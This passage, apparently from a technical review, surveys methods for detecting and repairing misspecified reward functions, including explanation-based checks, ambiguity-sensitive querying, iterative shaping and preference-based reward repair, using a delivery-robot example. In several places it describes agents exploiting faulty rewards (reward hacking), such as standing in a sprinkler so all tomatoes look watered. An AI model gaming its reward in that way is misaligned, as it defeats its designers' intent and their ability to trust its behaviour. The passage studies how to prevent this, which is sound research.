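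The first three tasks have linear rewards, and the other two have neural ones. For linear rewards, the agent had 128 trajectories and 64 rankings of explanations, and it compared explanations by cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the weights. For neural rewards, it had 1,024 trajectories and 256 rankings, and it compared explanations by straight-line distance. At ten seconds per ranking, a person would need about 11 minutes to provide the rankings for a linear reward and 43 minutes for a neural one.

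The table gives the average reward over 60 random seeds when the agent learned from ranked explanations. The "no explanations" column is for agents that learned only from ranked trajectories, using Bayesian REX or a similar method for neural networks.

| Task | No explanations | Gradient | LIME | Saliency | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
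| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradient explanations, the agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward in every task except AVNav. In AVNav, the explanations still prevented the worst failures, and the lowest reward was −4.7, compared with −24.0 without them. Exact gradients raised the AVNav average only to −4.08, so a neural reward can remain somewhat wrong even when the tester answers completely and without mistakes.

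In DogWalk, saliency explanations did far more harm than having no explanations. They showed that dogs were important but not whether stopping for them was good or bad, and a car that gives dogs a large weight with the wrong sign is more dangerous than one that ignores them. Exact saliency maps gave the same average of −15.6, as the proof about signs would suggest. The result also appeared in an earlier workshop paper on a slightly different version of the task, where the averages were −13.5 with saliency and −6.1 without explanations. In WaterWorld, saliency was enough because the only doubt was whether water or location mattered.

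LIME did as well as the gradient on linear rewards, where the two are identical, but worse on AVNav. Mahmud and colleagues attribute the worse result to LIME combining many nearby states, which can spread an error in one ranking to all of them.

One safety figure is hard to reconcile with the table. With ranked gradient or LIME explanations, the DogWalk car still ran into risks 11% of the time, and Mahmud and colleagues describe the penalty for this as large. Yet its average reward was only 0.01 below the best possible. Both figures could be right if the best policy also runs into some of these risks.

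More trajectories could not replace explanations. Mahmud and colleagues varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048, and accuracy on new situations stopped improving at 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural ones. Accuracy also levelled off as the number of ranked explanations grew, but not until 64 for linear rewards. If each ranking had halved the candidates, far fewer should have been enough, since 64 halvings would leave about one in 18 billion billion.

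The comparison favours REVEALE in one respect, because REVEALE received dozens of answers from a tester who knew the true reward, while the agents without explanations received no extra help. The extra trajectories came from the same source as the original ones, so they contained nothing new. In a stronger baseline, the same tester would have ranked made-up trajectories that included a lone dog or some lava. Mahmud and colleagues argue that such situations may be risky to demonstrate or hard to foresee, but an agent can generate them in simulation.

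*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) takes roughly this approach. Its robot learns from demonstrations, works out which features the person neglected, and asks the person to choose between two trajectories that differ in those features. It also says which features it is unsure about. The delivery robot would say it was unsure about wet floors and show one trip that crossed a wet floor and one that didn't. In simulation, concentrating the questions on neglected features improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The person judges behaviour instead of weights, and the explanation only directs their attention.

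### Starting from a written reward

A designer who has written a reward has no ranked trajectories to give the robot. Rankings of trips by the written reward would contain its error. The delivery reward ranks the shortcut above the corridor, which requires a wet-floor weight above −2. The tester's choice of −5 over 0 requires a weight below −2.5. With the other two weights fixed, no wet-floor weight can satisfy both.

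The posterior therefore has to come from another kind of evidence. In the workshop paper *REVEALE*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein note that any Bayesian method can replace Bayesian REX if it supplies its own likelihood. Inverse reward design has a suitable likelihood. For the locked building, it left wet-floor weights of −5, 0 and +5 equally probable. The robot could explain the written reward first and then use the other candidates as alternatives.

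The two methods would complement each other. Inverse reward design can work out which weights nobody has tested, and a tester could judge them, so the robot would not have to assume the worst about them all. The combination would be slow, because inverse reward design needs so much planning. Mahmud and colleagues did not test it.

For a simple written reward, most of the explanation would tell the designer nothing new, because the gradient only repeats the 10 and the −1 they wrote. The zeros are more useful because they list what the robot can detect but the reward ignores, including the wet floor, and the designer can check that list for omissions. But a robot with hundreds of sensors would produce hundreds of zeros, most of them harmless, and the designer would have to pick out the one that matters. A designer who believes the shortcut is locked might also see nothing wrong with a zero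 for the wet floor. Explanations help more with a neural reward, or with a long program that combines many terms, because even the author may not know how much each feature counts.

### The assumption of a perfect tester

No people took part in the experiments. The proofs assume that every ranking is correct. For linear rewards, the algorithm also depends on this assumption, because one wrong ranking permanently sets the probability of the intended reward to zero.

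The tester and the agent must also agree on how to measure the similarity of two explanations. Suppose a tester compares (10, −1, 0) with (15, −1, −4). By straight-line distance, the first is 4 from the intended weights and the second is 5, so the tester picks the first. But the second reward is the better choice because it would send the robot down the corridor. Both routes deliver the parcel, so the extra 5 for delivery doesn't affect which one the robot takes. If the agent interprets the answer by cosine similarity, as it did for linear rewards in the experiments, it wrongly rules out the intended reward, because the second explanation has a similarity of 0.99 to the intended weights and the first only 0.93.

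Real testers are unlikely to compute either measure. They may look only at the feature they care about most, or check only the signs of the attributions. Researchers also train image-recognition models to give the right explanations, and Hong, Chen and colleagues find in *From Attribution to Action* that poor supervision of the explanations can make a model worse. Mahmud and colleagues list guarantees for less accurate testers as future work in their later summary.

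REVEALE draws its test states from the training data, either at random or as the tester chooses. For a linear reward the choice doesn't matter, because the explanation is the same in every state. A neural reward can have sensible explanations in all the familiar states and still be wrong in others, so passing every test doesn't prove that the reward is right. Mahmud and colleagues also left choosing good test states automatically for later work.

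More generally, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question methods that begin with a posterior over rewards, arguing that people may find it hard to supply the prior probabilities and that learning them may be unreliable. The prior matters a great deal for the delivery robot, because the ranked trips provide no information about the wet floor.

### When the features have no names

A tester can judge a feature's score only if they know what the feature means, as with "wet floor" but not the 37th input of a neural network. All five test tasks used features that a person could name. But many robots work from camera images, where the faster methods for learning rewards first learn their own features. Bayesian REX does this for Atari games, which makes the posterior quick to compute, but the learned features have no names, so the reward is hard to explain.

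One remedy is to make the reward depend on named concepts that people can understand. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes such a reward and a way to choose which examples to ask people to label. Someone still has to think of the concepts, and if none of them covers wetness, inspecting the reward would not show that wetness is missing.

Another approach is to explain the reward through behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) proposes showing a person a trajectory next to an altered version that earns a different reward. In its example, a car earns 4 for driving in a straight line and 2 for the alternative, and the user forms a hypothesis about the reason. The delivery designer would see 6 for the corridor and 8 for the shortcut, and could object without reading any weights. But the robot could not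 infer from the comparison whether the designer objected to the wet floor or to something else about the shortcut.

The reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during training outputs a single number and isn't given a list of features, but an explanation of it can be a sentence. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a second language model to describe what the reward model seems to reward, such as a particular style of answer. They test whether adding the described behaviour to a low-scoring answer raises its score and whether removing it from a high-scoring one lowers it. They then train the explainer to favour descriptions that pass both tests.

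He and colleagues also use the descriptions to repair the reward model. They select descriptions of behaviour unrelated to answer quality and add that behaviour to answers people had rejected. They then train the reward model on the edited pairs until it prefers the better answer despite the added behaviour. They report that this made the model more resistant to reward hacking and largely preserved its general judgement.

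An explanation of a large network may be false, and the editing tests are meant to catch this. REVEALE avoids the problem by using linear rewards, whose gradients are always accurate. Across three reward models, only 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed both tests. Some may have failed because the edits changed other things too, but a tester who accepted these descriptions without checking would often try to repair a fault that didn't exist.

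Numerical attribution scores for a large network can also mislead. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how much each internal component of two language reward models added to the reward, then swapped the component's activity between a good and a bad answer and measured how the reward changed. The rank correlation between the two measurements would be close to 1 if the first predicted the second, but it averaged −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. This suggests testing an attribution before asking anyone to approve it, for example by changing the feature and checking that the reward moves as predicted. The finding does not show that REVEALE's attributions would fail, because Nadaf's scores are for parts of the network rather than features of the answer, and they are not gradients.

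## Whether people can judge and use explanations of a reward

REVEALE's tester was a program that knew the true reward, although Mahmud and colleagues call explanation-based checks simple and effective for non-experts. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that no study seemed to have compared a broad set of reward explanations on human subjects. Most studies since then concern explanations of a model's decisions, not of its reward. They suggest that the tester's job is harder than it seems.

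### Guessing the reward from an explanation

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. They rewarded one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which reward each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

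| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The saliency map was the only feature attribution of the four, and people who saw it did no better than chance. For every reward, their most common answer was wrong. They most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Even people who felt very confident about a saliency map were right only 24.4% of the time.

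These maps highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's next action. REVEALE instead scores named features of the reward, which should be easier to interpret, especially if the scores have signs. With the chart of expected rewards, people recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, but did little better than chance on the others. The agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

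Even an accurate view of a reward may not be enough for people to judge it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested whether participants could select reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. They succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw an alignment score for each one. This matters for REVEALE because the gradient of a linear reward is just its list of weights. A tester who sees a wet-floor weight of −1.5 still has to work out that the delivery robot will cross the wet floor because the shortcut saves two steps.

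### When the attribution is partly wrong

Attributions are exact for a linear reward but can be inaccurate for a neural network. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much inaccuracy people can tolerate. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by one region of each graph. A highlighted area, which looked like a feature attribution, overlapped with that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

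Participants' predictions were worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who understood the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so a tester might not notice a misleading explanation.

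Baer and colleagues deliberately chose graphs that meant nothing to the participants. A tester who knows what a wet floor is has an advantage over them, at least in spotting an odd-looking score.

Attributions for real networks can be poor. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on 116 internal features of a language model. When the researchers changed the features directly, the size of the SHAP scores correlated at only about 0.26 with the size of the effects, and the direction of the scores was almost unrelated to the direction of the effects. Nadaf's attributions for reward models also failed to predict the effects of changes, and Nadaf suggests that other pathways in the network compensate when one component changes.

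Tests on simulated users cannot establish how well people would use explanations of a reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* tested its explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. The network's reward predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values. Favoring short explanations helped the network little, but according to the paper, people, unlike networks, can draw conclusions about only a few features at once. Choosing explanations that suit the network could therefore make them worse for people.

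### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

A person may find it easier to respond if the robot just says which feature it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. In the paper's example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

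ASQ uses a version of noisily rational choice with a separate β for each feature. The probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(Σᵢ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is its weight in the intended reward and βᵢ is how much attention the person pays to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, so a feature that the person neglects looks the same as one that doesn't matter. Both tend to vary widely between demonstrations, while a feature that the person cares about and attends to stays nearly constant.

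The method works as follows:

1. Compute the variance of each feature across the initial demonstrations.
2. Compare it with the variances that simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to the feature and when they ignore it.
3. Calculate the probability of each possible set of neglected features, and choose the most probable set.
4. Tell the person, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for new demonstrations that focus on it.
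5. Fit a single reward to both sets of demonstrations. For the initial set, use a low β for the named features and a high β for the rest. For the new set, do the reverse.

The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

Suppose the shortcut is open and the designer steers the delivery robot on five trips without thinking about the wet floor. Two of the trips cross it. The number of deliveries has a variance of 0, and the number of crossings has a variance of 0.3. The number of steps also varies, and ASQ treats the features' variances as independent, so it might flag both steps and crossings. If it flags only the wet floor, the designer thinks about it and takes the corridor on three new trips.

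In this example, the wet-floor penalty is either 0 or 10, and the two values are equally likely beforehand. If the robot uses β = 1 for every feature on all eight trips, the two careless crossings are strong evidence against the penalty of 10, and its probability falls to about 5%. If the robot instead uses 1 for a high β and 0 for a low one, as step 5 requires, the first five trips provide no evidence about the floor. Each new trip then doubles the odds of the penalty of 10, which raises its probability to 89%.

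ASQ would not find the omission in the locked building. Every trip there avoids the wet floor, whatever the designer wants, so the variance is zero. That would look like careful attention to the floor if the simulated demonstrators had an open shortcut. If they faced the same locked door, their variances would also be zero, and comparing them with the designer's would give no information.

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a coffee cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. A simulated demonstrator neglected one or two of these goals in ten demonstrations, then gave up to five more. With one neglected goal, ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about random features in all four cases, and came close to a version that was given the neglected goal. With two neglected goals it still did better, by an amount that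 depended on the pair. ASQ also matched or beat random questions when the researchers added four irrelevant objects. However, the simulated demonstrator ignored every goal that the robot didn't name, which is close to what ASQ assumes and more extreme than a person is likely to be.

### Twelve people and a Franka arm

For the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm, made by Franka, by guiding it with their hands. Merker and colleagues had three hypotheses about explanations: they would lead to better rewards, they would reduce the teacher's workload, and people would prefer them. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions:

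- **Unguided:** the robot asked for a demonstration and said nothing else.
- **Rollout:** the robot first showed how it would currently do the task.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was unsure about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The robot had learned too little about distance from people in one task and about distance from the laptop in the other. Participants knew all the goals in advance. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether ASQ can find it.

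| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The results supported only the hypothesis about rewards. Explanation differed from each of the other conditions by a statistically significant but small amount, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards in the test set. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people liked knowing exactly what to focus on, while others found it easier to correct a path they had seen.

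Most of the improvement seems to have come from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues used ASQ's weighting only in the explanation condition because, they argued, the robot couldn't otherwise assume where people's attention was. Without the weighting, the explanation condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot that reweighted the demonstrations without explaining its uncertainty might therefore do about as well, although 12 people are too few to rule out a benefit from the explanation.

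Explanations changed what people attended to. Participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature after an explanation, whereas after a rollout they often misjudged what the robot had failed to learn. Explanations also made them less consistent about the other goals. But their average distance from the named person or laptop hardly changed, and the distances varied more between participants. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than before. Others stayed as far away as they could. The robot had named the feature without specifying what information it needed, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

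ASQ also doesn't include a question about whether the feature matters. A delivery designer who doesn't mind the wet floor would have to show that indifference through demonstrations instead of just answering "no". Merker and colleagues propose that future work ask this question first.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. Another 12 people answered ten questions for each task, with and without an explanation that named the doubtful feature. Explanations significantly improved the learned reward, made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Concentrating the robot's uncertainty on the neglected feature also improved the reward, and the two changes together worked best. But as in the earlier study, the robot interprets answers differently after an explanation, so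 better answers may not account for all of the improvement in the reward.

Participants found choosing between trajectories much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, with average ratings of 3.8 and 31.7 out of 100. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued, because answers focused on that feature contained no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. For the delivery robot, such answers could show that the designer dislikes wet floors, but not whether avoiding one is worth two extra steps.

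### Explaining a complaint to the agent

People can also give explanations to the agent. Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, developed ITERS, which starts from a written reward and repeats these steps:

1. Train the agent for a while and show the person its ten best trajectories according to the current reward.
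2. The person marks any stretch of bad behaviour and says why it is bad, by naming a feature, pointing to the actions or stating a rule, such as a limit on how often the speed may change.
3. Generate 10,000 similar examples for each marked stretch. Keep whatever the person named and randomise the rest.
4. Train a neural network on these examples to predict how often the person has marked behaviour like this.
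5. Subtract the prediction, multiplied by a number λ, from the written reward, and continue training.

The printed formula adds the last term, but Gajcin and colleagues describe it as a penalty that grows with each mark, so it has to lower the reward.

Suppose the delivery designer sees the robot cross the wet floor, marks the crossing and names wetness as the reason. With λ = 1 and a penalty that counts once per trip, the shortcut's return falls from 8 to 7, and the robot still crosses because the corridor returns only 6. A second mark in the next round makes the two routes equal, and a third lowers the shortcut to 5, so the robot takes the corridor. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty should be. Because the generated examples keep the wetness and randomise the location, the penalty should also apply to wet floors elsewhere.

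Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks with faulty rewards.

| Task | Missing from the written reward | Behaviour marked | Reason given | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | The actions | 3 |
| Highway driving | Penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | Sideways position | 123.33 |
| Stock management | Delivery costs | More than five orders in a week | A rule on the number of orders | 4.34 |

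In the grid world, the written reward penalised moving forward but not turning, so the agent turned on the spot and never reached the goal. With the best λ, ITERS performed about as well in the grid world and the stock task as an agent trained on the true reward. On the highway, it reduced lane changes to that agent's level. ITERS needed many more marks on the highway because a car can weave between lanes in many different ways.

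A program gave all the feedback, and it always identified the bad behaviour and gave the right reason. The researchers set λ by hand, and the best value ranged from 0.1 in the grid world to 2 on the highway. When λ was too small, ITERS did not correct the fault within the allotted rounds, while the largest value in the grid world slowed learning. They did not compare ITERS with a version that had no explanations, so the experiments don't show how much work the explanations save.

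Some evidence suggests that people can give this kind of feedback. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning to fix a program that played a clone of Super Mario Bros. Users could pause the game and ask why the program had taken one action or hadn't taken another. The answer was a sentence that they could edit to change the relevant features, the action or the goal. The program then trained in similar situations for up to about 30 seconds and updated its policy for those situations.

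Twelve of the 13 users got the program through a level it had been failing, and they took about 25 minutes on average to fix its three faults. Eight made every change they wanted. Most preferred to ask why the program had not taken a particular action, so they could compare its choice with their own. The study had no comparison group, so some users might have done as well without explanations. As with ICoPro, the edits changed the policy, not the reward.

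### What each design asks of the person

| | REVEALE | ASQ | ITERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Ranked trajectories | Demonstrations | A written reward |
| Who explains | The agent | The robot | The person |
| What they explain | How much each feature contributes to the reward | Which feature is in doubt | Why some behaviour is bad |
| What the person does | Approves, corrects or ranks attributions | Demonstrates the task again with that feature in mind | Spots bad behaviour and gives the reason |
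| People in the tests | None | 12 | None |

REVEALE is the most intellectually demanding, because the tester has to judge how much a feature should count. ASQ relies on a skill the person may already have, but they must be able to perform the task and guess what the robot needs to learn. With ITERS, people only have to recognise bad behaviour, which is often easy, but the reason they give strongly affects what the robot learns. If the delivery robot's designer named the turn into the shortcut instead of the wet floor, ITERS would generate 10,000 misleading examples, and the robot would avoid the shortcut even when the floor was dry.

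A designer who believes the shortcut is locked would have no reason to give ASQ a demonstration that goes near the door. ITERS would show this designer a recording of the robot going through the door, which would reveal the fault and correct the false belief, provided the robot trains in a building where the door is open.

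## Repairing the reward from preferences when the other information is missing

A designer may be able to watch two deliveries and say which they prefer even if they have no record of the environment they had in mind, can't name a better action and find a list of feature scores meaningless. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed preference-based reward repair (PBRR) to learn from such comparisons. Like ITERS, it keeps the written reward and learns a term to add to it, but the person doesn't have to mark the bad behaviour or give a reason.

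### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

The repaired reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is a neural network that outputs a correction for each move from s to s′ by action a. At the start, g is zero everywhere. The method also needs a reference policy, a known and usually imperfect way of acting, such as an older controller or a few hand-written rules. Each round has four steps:

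1. Train an agent on the current repaired reward.
2. Record k trajectories from this agent and k from the reference policy.
3. Pair every trajectory from the agent with every one from the reference policy, and ask a person which of each pair is better.
4. Train a new g on all the preferences collected so far.

An agent that exploits a faulty reward may do so every time. The delivery robot always crosses the wet floor, so comparing two of its own trips would reveal nothing about the floor. If the reference policy is an older robot that uses the corridor, pairing a trip from each robot contrasts the two routes, but an older robot that also crossed the floor would be useless as a reference.

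### Lowering rewards that were too high

PBRR uses the noisily rational formula with β = 1, which gives the corridor a 12% chance of being preferred under the written reward. A correction of −5 on the wet floor lowers the shortcut's return from 8 to 3 and raises that chance to 95%. If the designer prefers the corridor, training g to make this preference more probable correctly lowers the shortcut's return relative to the corridor's.

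But a correction of +5 on the corridor would also give 95%, because only the difference matters. If the network attached the whole bonus to the first corridor cell, the robot would go back and forth collecting it and never deliver the parcel. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore train g on a loss with three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻.

- **L_pref** is low when the repaired reward makes the person's preferences probable. It is the negative logarithm of their probability, although the printed formula omits the minus sign.
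- **L⁺** covers pairs that the written reward already ranks as the person does. It averages g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ, and so discourages any change.
- **L⁻** covers pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It averages g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory only, so lowering the reward of the other one carries no penalty.

For the delivery robot, L⁻ is 25 with the bonus on the corridor and 0 with the penalty on the wet floor, so training favours the penalty. Favouring penalties suits rewards that are too generous, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking by such overestimates, and its method is meant to weaken learning updates where overestimates are likely. PBRR can also raise rewards that are too low, because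 λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as more pairs agree with the written reward.

A preference between whole trips doesn't show which step was wrong. The network could attach the −5 to wetness, to the turn into the shortcut or to the last step before the shelf. Any of these would fix the route in this building, but only the first would help in other buildings.

Preferences can also give the wrong size of correction. Suppose the intended penalty is 4 and the designer prefers the corridor in all 361 comparisons. With that penalty, the formula would predict about 43 answers against the corridor, so g will tend to make the penalty too large. If g reaches −10, the robot might not cross even when the corridor is blocked, although the designer would value the crossing at 4.

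### Four tests with simulated preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulations that earlier researchers had used to study reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores political cost | Imitates governments' real measures | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
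| Controlling cars that merge onto a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Some of the rival methods learned a reward from preferences alone. Another, from Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues' *Residual Reward Models* (2025), also added a learned correction to the written reward, but compared only the agent's own trajectories and used only the first term of the loss. Others, based on Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024), penalised the agent for deviating from the reference policy. The researchers used the true reward to choose the form and strength of this penalty, which gave these methods an advantage.

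After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every other method in three tasks and matched the best of them in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task, and it always outperformed the reference policy. Its results were also steadier, whereas the other methods often got worse after receiving more preferences. This matters because a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

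These results came from three random seeds. A revised version of the paper added six more seeds, mostly run for fewer rounds. PBRR was significantly better than each rival method in at least one round in every task except traffic, and no rival was significantly better once PBRR had received preferences. Requiring only one significant round is a lenient standard because each task had several rounds, but PBRR also did better on average from the second round on.

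### Which parts of the method matter

Both the reference policy and the new loss contributed to PBRR's performance. With only the first term of the loss, PBRR was less stable and earned less true reward in all four tasks. Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt performance only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The competing methods that also corrected the written reward were still less efficient than PBRR when given the new loss, except in the traffic task.

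The tomato task shows what goes wrong without each part. Cao and colleagues' method started with an agent that passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. The agent's better trajectories were those that watered more of these tomatoes, so the method kept raising the reward there and never explored the rest of the grid. Similarly, PBRR without the extra terms raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy instead of looking for other tomatoes.

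The repaired rewards also worked for new agents trained from different starting points. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training these agents for longer did no harm or helped. But in the insulin task, training far beyond the length used during the repair eventually hurt performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. The insulin reward is probably still misspecified, and the shorter training stops before the agent can exploit it.

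### What the theorems cover

Two of the paper's theorems bound PBRR's regret, the return it loses over T rounds by not acting optimally. The bound grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The theorems assume that returns are a weighted sum of known features. They cover a version of PBRR that checks whether another pair of policies would be much more informative to compare than the agent and the reference policy, and if so, compares that pair instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could not compute such pairs in the four main tasks, so they turned this step off.

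In tests of the full version on three random tasks with six states each, regret grew more slowly than √T. These tests used a smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem specifies, because the theorem's margin was too large to rule out any policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a theorem about the version they ran in the main tasks: once the agent's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. They say the theorem covers their experiments, but it assumes error-free preferences, a comparison of every possible pair of trajectories and perfectly optimised agents. It also assumes that people judge trajectories by how far each action falls short of the best one available. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward, a sample of trajectories and approximate training. The theorem therefore explains why the method might work but does not guarantee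 the experimental results.

A policy at least as good as the reference policy can also be far from optimal. The paper gives an example with four options in which one comparison leads the agent to an option better than the reference policy's. The written reward already ranks that option above the reference policy's, so PBRR makes no further correction and never tries a still better option that the written reward undervalues.

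### Whether it needs less than the other methods

The claim that PBRR assumes less than the earlier methods is clearly true of REVEALE, which needs ranked trajectories as well as explanations. PBRR also doesn't require the designer to write down their beliefs or name the right insulin dose.

PBRR needs far more answers than expectation alignment, though. Expectation alignment needed an average of at most about 14 questions in its tests, although its grid worlds were much smaller. At ten seconds per comparison, one round of PBRR would take an hour in the tomato task and more than 17 hours in the pandemic task. Ten seconds is optimistic, because each pandemic trajectory has 192 steps with 312 numbers per step. Sorting the 158 trajectories in a pandemic round from best to worst would save time, since it would take roughly 1,000 comparisons instead of 6,241.

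A program, not a person, made all of these comparisons, sampling the answers using the true reward because expert labels would have been too expensive. A program could also have used that reward to simulate corrective actions, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and ICoPro could have run on the pandemic and tomato tasks, which have only three and four actions. The tests therefore don't show that preferences are easier to obtain than corrections.

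The simulated judge also differed from a human one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose to use whole trajectories because people seem to judge short clips by the quality of the decisions, not by the reward collected. In the insulin task, however, they had to cut trajectories into thirds to save memory. They used a discount factor of 0.99, which put more than 99% of the weight on the first 500 of a segment's 1,920 steps, whereas a doctor would be very unlikely to ignore the later steps.

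In the tomato task, PBRR still worked with slightly noisier answers but did worse when the noise doubled, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. The experiments did not test consistent errors, such as those caused by false beliefs.

A reference policy is easier to supply than it sounds, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests. But the person has to see it do something better than the agent's bad behaviour. If a random delivery robot wandered for ten steps without delivering, its intended return would be −10. With a wet-floor penalty of 10, the shortcut returns −2, so the designer would prefer the robot that crossed the wet floor. The written reward gives the same ranking, so PBRR would not correct the fault. The written reward also has to contain some useful information. When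 the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in the tomato task, PBRR did not recover good behaviour.

Finally, PBRR trains a new agent in every round, and people can object to a bad behavior only after that agent has shown it. This usually requires a simulator in which the behavior can occur, such as one where the shortcut is open.

The simulator may be wrong too. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to repair a learned simulator instead of a reward. In its example, one simulated agent reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person who is asked which agent did the task better might choose the first and reinforce the simulator's error. *RENEW* therefore collects preferences about which trajectory is more physically realistic.

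### Residual reward models

Cao and colleagues' method suits a written reward that already leads the agent towards the goal. A neural network learns the correction, or residual, from preferences between short clips of the agent's behaviour. The researchers first rescale the written reward to a standard size and limit each correction to between −1 and 1.

This limit would matter for the delivery robot if the reward kept its original scale. The shortcut has two steps, so the corrections could lower its return by at most 2, which is only enough to make the two routes' returns equal. To make the corridor the better route, the network would also have to raise the corridor's reward, which PBRR tries to avoid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the limit when they tested this method as a baseline, which would have put it at a disadvantage unless they also rescaled the written rewards.

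Cao and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, with hand-written rewards such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object. The method learned substantially faster than PEBBLE, a standard method that learns a reward from preferences alone. It was also less sensitive to mistakes in the preferences. When 10% of the preferences in a button-pressing task were wrong, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a method without a hand-written reward. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

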